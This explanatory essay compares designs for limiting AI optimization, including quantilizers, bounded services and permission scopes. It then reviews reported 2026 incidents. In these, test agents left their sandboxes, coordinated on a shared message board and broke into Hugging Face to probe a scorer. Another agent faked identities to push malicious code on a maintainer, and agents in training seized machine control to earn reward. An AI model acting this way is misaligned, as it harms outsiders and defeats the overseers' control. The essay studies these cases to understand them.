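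### Settling for less than the best plan

The two previous designs change what the agent maximizes. A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough instead of maximizing. If the room AI needs at least a 95% chance of success, a second battery is enough, and the AI has no reason to go further.

But it also has no reason to avoid going further. Felling the trees and tricking the operator also pass the 95% test, and the AI may choose whichever plan it thinks of first. If the owner demands 98%, the battery fails and only the two drastic plans pass. Lowering the standard to 90% would also let the AI rely on the present battery, but it rules out none of the other plans. Telling the AI to choose the acceptable plan that takes the least effort could make things worse, because tricking the operator might take only one phone call.

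Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit how hard an agent optimizes without making it indifferent between mild and drastic plans. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a maximizer that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a distribution of fairly safe actions, such as those people take in the same situation. It ranks them by how well they achieve its goal, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random.

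Suppose we ask 1,000 building managers to protect the vaccine. Six hundred rely on the existing battery, 395 buy a second one, four have the trees cut down and one tricks the grid operator. A quantilizer with q set to 10% considers the 100 most effective choices, which are the trick, the four tree removals and 95 of the battery purchases.

| Plan | Human managers | Quantilizer, q = 10% | Quantilizer, q = 1% |
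|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the present battery | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Buy a second battery | 39.5% | 95% | 50% |
| Have the trees felled | 0.4% | 4% | 40% |
| Trick the grid operator | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The 10% quantilizer gives the vaccine about a 97.1% chance of survival, compared with 92.8% for the average manager. It makes no plan more than 1/q (here, 10) times as likely as it was among the managers, so the expected harm is at most ten times theirs, however badly the designer specified the goal. This is an advantage over an impact penalty, which can fail completely if it leaves out the hospital.

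The guarantee depends on how rarely the starting distribution produces harmful actions. If one manager in a thousand would do something catastrophic, a quantilizer might do it once in a hundred times. The guarantee also weakens with repeated use. At those rates, the chance of at least one such action over 100 separate decisions is about 63%, compared with about 10% for the managers. If the AI quantilizes each decision separately, a harmful plan that takes two decisions in a row could become a hundred times as likely.

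Yudkowsky measures optimization by improbability, which helps to explain why quantilizers are both safer and less capable. Picking from the best tenth of a distribution applies only about 3.3 bits of selection, since 2^3.3 is about 10. If none of the managers would have thought of a clever but harmless way to protect the vaccine, the quantilizer won't find one either. *Explained Simply Quantilizers* describes this as trading some capability for safety, and says that quantilizers are still theoretical.

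### Limiting the task and the permissions

Each of these designs assumes an agent that is free to consider all sorts of plans. K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, questions whether useful AI has to be this kind of agent. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services, including the service of developing new services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as delivering bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

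For the vaccine room, the owner might commission the AI to keep the air at 19 °C or above until Friday, using the heater, the battery and up to £500 at one approved supplier. The AI can buy a second battery if it costs £400, but has to ask the owner if it costs £2,000. It cannot contact the grid operator or a tree surgeon. When the task ends on Friday, the owner can check the result and commission another week.

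Drexler argues that a system with a bounded task doesn't need bounded knowledge. The room AI could know a lot about storms and power grids, which would help it decide when to charge the battery. He also argues that not every goal gives an agent reason to seek the usual instrumental aims, and that systems with bounded goals could provide a comprehensive range of services. But somebody still has to plan for the whole winter. If the owner leaves that to another AI, which commissions the weekly services, the question of whether to act outside the room comes up again for that AI.

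The £500 limit and the missing email account restrict the AI's permissions, not its goal. The scope of a goal is its target region and horizon. The scope of a permission is the set of actions someone has authorized the agent to take and what it may act on. Either scope can be narrow while the other is broad.

| | Narrow permission | Broad permission |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow goal** | Keep one room warm, using only its heater | Keep one room warm, with the owner's email account and credit card |
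| **Broad goal** | Reduce a city's energy use, by writing a report for the mayor | Reduce a city's energy use, with control of its power grid |

A narrow goal doesn't specify which means are acceptable, yet people may give an AI broad permissions because its goal sounds modest. In the codebase, "make the tests pass" describes only a result, which an AI could achieve by changing the settings of a server that other teams use. Its permissions have to be stated separately, for example as "change only the files in this folder".

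*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of language-model agents, scores task success and unauthorized changes separately. Each of its 201 office tasks has one list of conditions for success and another of authorized changes. If a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, and the agent cancels that meeting and then the whole series, a program records the second cancellation as collateral damage. If a request is ambiguous, no change is authorized until the agent has asked what the user meant.

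Across 11 models, 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of the runs that counted as successful included an unauthorized change. The second figure drops to 4.1% without the ambiguous tasks, which have no conditions for success and so count as successful automatically. The test doesn't measure how much harm a change did, so an unnecessary comment on a support ticket counts the same as a confidential email to the wrong person.

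A list of authorized changes avoids several problems with impact penalties. The owner can allow the purchase of a battery without finding a penalty weight that permits it, and the AI doesn't have to imagine a world in which it never acted. But someone has to write the list. *Task Success Is Not Enough* treats its own lists as an explicit default that others can check, not as the only correct boundary. A list can also prevent the AI from helping. If the coding AI finds a dangerous flaw in someone else's library, it may have permission to tell its owner but not to send a fix.

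Permissions can restrict an AI by withholding an ability or by forbidding its use. If the room AI has no email account, it can't email the grid operator, whatever its goal. If it has an account but is told not to use it, the restriction works only if the AI obeys. A maximizer that gives weight only to the vaccine has no reason to obey, except to avoid being caught. It may also have reason to seek wider permissions, for instance by exaggerating the danger of a power cut so that the owner raises the spending limit. It could do this within its existing permissions, because it has to be able to talk to its owner.

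## Do present AI systems stay inside the local tasks they are given?

In July 2026, OpenAI tested AI agents that had no direct internet access and whose instructions allowed only one way to complete the task. Hundreds of the agents still broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### From one program to another company's servers

The test, called ExploitGym, measures hacking skill. Each agent receives a program with a known security flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can install software but isn't supposed to reach the internet. The task concerns only the program the agent receives, so the other agents' work, the shared store of software packages and the rest of the internet are all outside it.

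The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Some agents with tasks they couldn't solve found they could leave each other messages in the package store. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of a group of Hugging Face's servers.

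About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the cyber classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products.

The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for information about how the scorer, the program that grades the test, worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the right flags without exploiting the flaws. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag and reject any obtained without exploiting the flaws. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting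 the flags they already had.

METR judged that the main motive for the attack was to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. It used an AI to sort the reasons 100 agents gave as they joined the attack during its busiest hour. Ninety-seven mentioned the scorer, and it seemed to be the main reason for about 60. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR didn't have time to check this sorting carefully, and found the two motives hard to separate. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test about one program.

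### Impossible tasks and long runs

The agents were much more likely to look outside if their tasks couldn't be solved. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been answered correctly by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task therefore came up there about 47 times as often as a solved one.

ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure, since a model shouldn't be able to solve an impossible task. Either the estimate is too high or models got some of their correct answers in ways the designers didn't intend.

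Agents that could work longer were also more likely to use the message board. OpenAI had given some of them far more computing time than its customers get, again to measure their full abilities. An agent that spends days on an impossible task has plenty of time to exhaust the approaches its instructions allow and start trying others.

### When the door to the internet is open

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test in which agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a flag. The agents didn't need to escape from anything, because AISI had given them internet access to download tools. It had also switched off the cyber classifiers. The local task covered the simulated network, so the public internet and everyone on it were outside the task.

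AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models in late July. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

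In the codebase example, a software maintainer may have to worry about a stranger who sends in a harmful change. This case resembles that one in reverse, because the stranger was an AI with its own local task.

The limits of that task were less clear than in ExploitGym. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but didn't cover what the agents could do with their internet access. AISI found that an error in the instructions had led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. That error can't fully explain why agents went outside the task's limits, because they sometimes did so even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

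In another test, by the security company Irregular, a model attacked a real website by mistake. It had to find hidden information in a simulated environment and had been told it had no internet access. OpenAI reports that a set-up error had left the connection open, and that the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. The model apparently took the website for part of the simulation and broke into it. It also found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular has reported related incidents involving other AI companies in the same test environment.

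### Rates and what they measure

The rates from these tests depend heavily on which agents or runs we count.

| Test | Agents or runs counted | Share that went outside |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, attack on Hugging Face | All agents launched | At most about 7% |
| ExploitGym, attack on Hugging Face | Agents on the message board at least four hours before the attack | Over 90% |
| AISI, open internet | All 122 runs | 8% |
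| AISI, open internet | 43 runs with Mythos 5 | 21% |
| AISI, open internet | 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% |
| AISI, open internet | 44 runs with the other five models | 0% |

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, so the 700 attackers were at most 7% of them. But almost every agent that had already found the message board joined the attack. The overall share is low because most agents never reached the situation in which the attack happened, so it gives little reassurance about what they would have done there.

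The evidence on OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is mixed. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, cites independent evaluations that OpenAI describes in the model's system card, its published safety report. In these tests, Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target relies on. It sometimes asked for permission, then continued without getting human approval.

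OpenAI's safety overview for Astra is more favourable. In realistic tests of web browsing and professional computer work, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorized actions. Both accounts can be true, since a model can be careful with an office calendar and still attack outsiders when its task is hacking. We therefore need to specify the task when we say whether a model stays inside it.

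OpenAI's products may also differ greatly from its test environments. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised computer infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual standing instructions and harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. A hundredfold drop would reduce the 8% in AISI's test to 0.08%, which is still about eight cases in every ten thousand runs. However, OpenAI measured a different behaviour, so its result may not carry over.

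### Means, misunderstanding or habit?

The simplest explanation is that the agents acted outside their assigned tasks to score well on them. AISI says its agents acted fundamentally to complete the task. The large share of unsolved tasks on the ExploitGym message board fits this explanation, since an agent that can pass by permitted means has less to gain from looking elsewhere.

One ExploitGym agent compared the risks much as a maximizer would. It considered interfering with the scoring process but dropped the plan after estimating that this would help in fewer than 5% of cases, while the risk of ruining its result might be over 20%. In terms of the earlier break-even condition, the induced threat was, by its estimates, larger than the threat the action would remove.

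But many agents did things that could only lower their own scores. METR found that some volunteered for experiments likely to wreck their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents. One reasoned that its own chance of success was probably close to zero, so it had little to lose. Others set up ways to send back information after their own runs had ended, and described this as altruistic. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't take even a small risk to help the others. So the agents were sometimes pursuing something broader than the task they had been given.

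Misunderstanding clearly explains the Irregular case, in which the model had been told that it was offline. In July, Fortune (2026) suggested a similar explanation for the Hugging Face case, reporting that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and may not have thought of its actions as cheating. The records METR later examined count strongly against that explanation. One agent wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another admitted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

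At least one agent recognized the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another agent asked the others whether it could email a real researcher to request access to some data. One of them vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent complied. The agents could therefore recognize limits and sometimes respected them, but they seldom let those limits stop the attack. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none alerted one.

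The agents may have known where their task ended but been wrong about who could extend it. Other agents sent them requests and assignments on the message board, and some of them treated the board as an authority that could approve or forbid actions. Of the 100 agents whose reasons METR sorted, 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, and this training may have made such requests look legitimate.

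AISI can't yet say when the agents in its test realized that they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed the whole situation was fictional. An agent that invents false identities to fool someone it believes is a character in a test shows a worrying skill, but not the same disregard for real people as an agent that knows the person is real.

The remaining explanation is that training had taught the models to go outside their tasks. OpenAI found direct evidence of this in its training records. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a simulated social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and was rewarded. In another task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access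 the original, copied it and was also rewarded.

Rewards like these make the behaviour that earned them more likely. OpenAI reports that agents probed forbidden infrastructure more often as one training run that contributed to the research model progressed. They communicated with each other without authorization at about the same rate throughout, but shared more significant information over time. They had been leaving each other notes in the package store since May, two months before the attack, starting with a request for a missing file.

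A habit of this kind could operate with little deliberation. In a separate study of cyber tests, AISI defined cheating as taking an out-of-scope action, and found that every model it tested for this attempted it. The models often didn't reason about cheating beforehand and didn't reliably admit it when asked. If agents do act out of habit in this way, the reasons they write down may leave out much of what drives their actions.

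The most plausible explanation for the Hugging Face attack is that the agents were both pursuing a score and acting on habits from training. These explanations are compatible, because training had rewarded agents for going outside their tasks' limits when that helped them succeed. However, the evidence for habit comes mostly from OpenAI's own reviews, and METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. METR's findings are also weaker because it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' records, and copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis, but isn't confident it would have noticed any.

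### How to separate the explanations

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a method for investigating cases like these. It divides the possible causes into system factors such as training and design, contextual factors such as the agent's inputs and surroundings, and cognitive errors in what the agent observes, understands, decides or does. It links each cause to the information an investigator would need to test it. In the Hugging Face attack, rewards for probing would be a system factor, the impossible tasks would be a contextual factor, and a mistaken belief about the board's authority would be a cognitive error.

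The causes can act together, so a record of one incident may not show how much each contributed. Experiments that change one thing at a time would be more informative, because the three explanations predict different results.

| Change to the test | If outside action was a means to the score | If the agent misunderstood the limits | If it was a habit from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make every task solvable by permitted means | Much less outside action | Little change while the limits stay unclear | Some outside action continues |
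| State exactly what the agent may touch and who may change this | Little change unless breaking the rules lowers the score | Much less outside action | Some outside action continues |
| Convince the agent that nothing outside can affect its score | Almost no outside action | Little change in accidental breaches | Some outside action continues |
| Retrain the model without rewards for going out of bounds | Continues if the agent can work out that it helps | Little change | Much less outside action |

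The existing cases serve as rough versions of some of these tests. ExploitGym's instructions were explicit about the permitted route, and hundreds of agents still left it, so unclear limits can't have been the main cause there. Some of AISI's agents acted outside the task even though they could have solved it as intended, which suggests that outside action wasn't only a last resort. It might still have looked easier than the permitted solution.

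OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is harder to interpret because OpenAI changed the instructions and the harness together. The new instructions may have made the limits clearer, the new harness may have removed some opportunities to exceed them, or the model may have behaved better because the setting looked like ordinary use. Testing each change separately would help distinguish these explanations.

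METR has called for independent investigators to examine training as well, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes, The Decoder reports. Comparing copies of the model saved at different stages of training could answer the first two questions. If copies saved before probing was rewarded stayed within the limits of an impossible task and later copies didn't, that would be good evidence that the model had learned the habit, especially if retraining without those rewards removed it.

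### Nothing outside was threatening the target

These cases show AI systems acting far outside small tasks, but not to protect a target they already held from an outside threat. The ExploitGym agents went to Hugging Face to look for something that might help them pass. Hugging Face posed no danger to them comparable to the danger a storm poses to a warm room, whose air it can cool.

Their tasks were also to reach a state once, by retrieving a flag and getting a pass. A maintenance goal would have given them something to protect afterwards. Many of them also began with almost no chance of success by permitted means. The argument from residual risk concerns an agent that is already 99.9% sure of success and still acts outside its target region to gain a little more. An agent with almost no chance of success by permitted means has reason to look for help elsewhere even if it isn't a maximizer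 and would settle for a 50% chance.

The doubts about the scorer are closer to that argument, since many agents already had the right flag and kept working because they feared it wouldn't count. But they thought rejection was likely, whereas the broom keeps fetching water because of a tiny remaining doubt. The agent that considered a small remaining doubt, of less than 5%, decided not to act on it.

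METR describes one small case of agents protecting their files. Some agents had made easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack, and stored them in the hope that the test would load them. One agent offered to keep checking another's stored file and replace it if it vanished, in return for the same service. That way, a file would still be watched if the run that stored it crashed. This is a maintenance goal pursued with help from outside the agent's sandbox, much as Omohundro expected systems to protect themselves by spreading copies. But the agents needed the files only until they passed the test, and the arrangement was one of very few such trades that METR found.

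The agents didn't defend their access to Hugging Face in any comparable way. When the company shut them out on 13 July, most of those on the message board had already stopped running. Of the remaining agents that METR quotes, two decided to wait and another posted that its access no longer worked.

Controlled tests of maintenance goals have examined whether AI systems keep to a target, rather than whether they act elsewhere to defend it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) gave language models simple simulated tasks, including keeping a quantity near a target level over many steps. The models often did well at first, but in some runs they began to increase the quantity without limit, and after that they usually didn't recover. A room AI with this fault would heat the room to 40 °C. The tasks gave the models no distant place in which to defend the target.

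A direct test would combine the two kinds of experiment. Researchers could put an agent in charge of a simulated vaccine room whose battery gives it a 99% chance of lasting the winter, and give the agent access to a simulated grid operator. The agent could raise the room's chance to 99.9% by getting the operator to cut off a hospital's district first. The researchers would state the limits of the agent's permissions clearly and use a model that had never been rewarded for breaking such limits. They could vary the size of the gain, the chance of getting caught and the length of the winter. If the agent interfered with the grid more often when the winter was longer, even though the room was already nearly safe, its behavior would match the prediction of the argument from residual risk.
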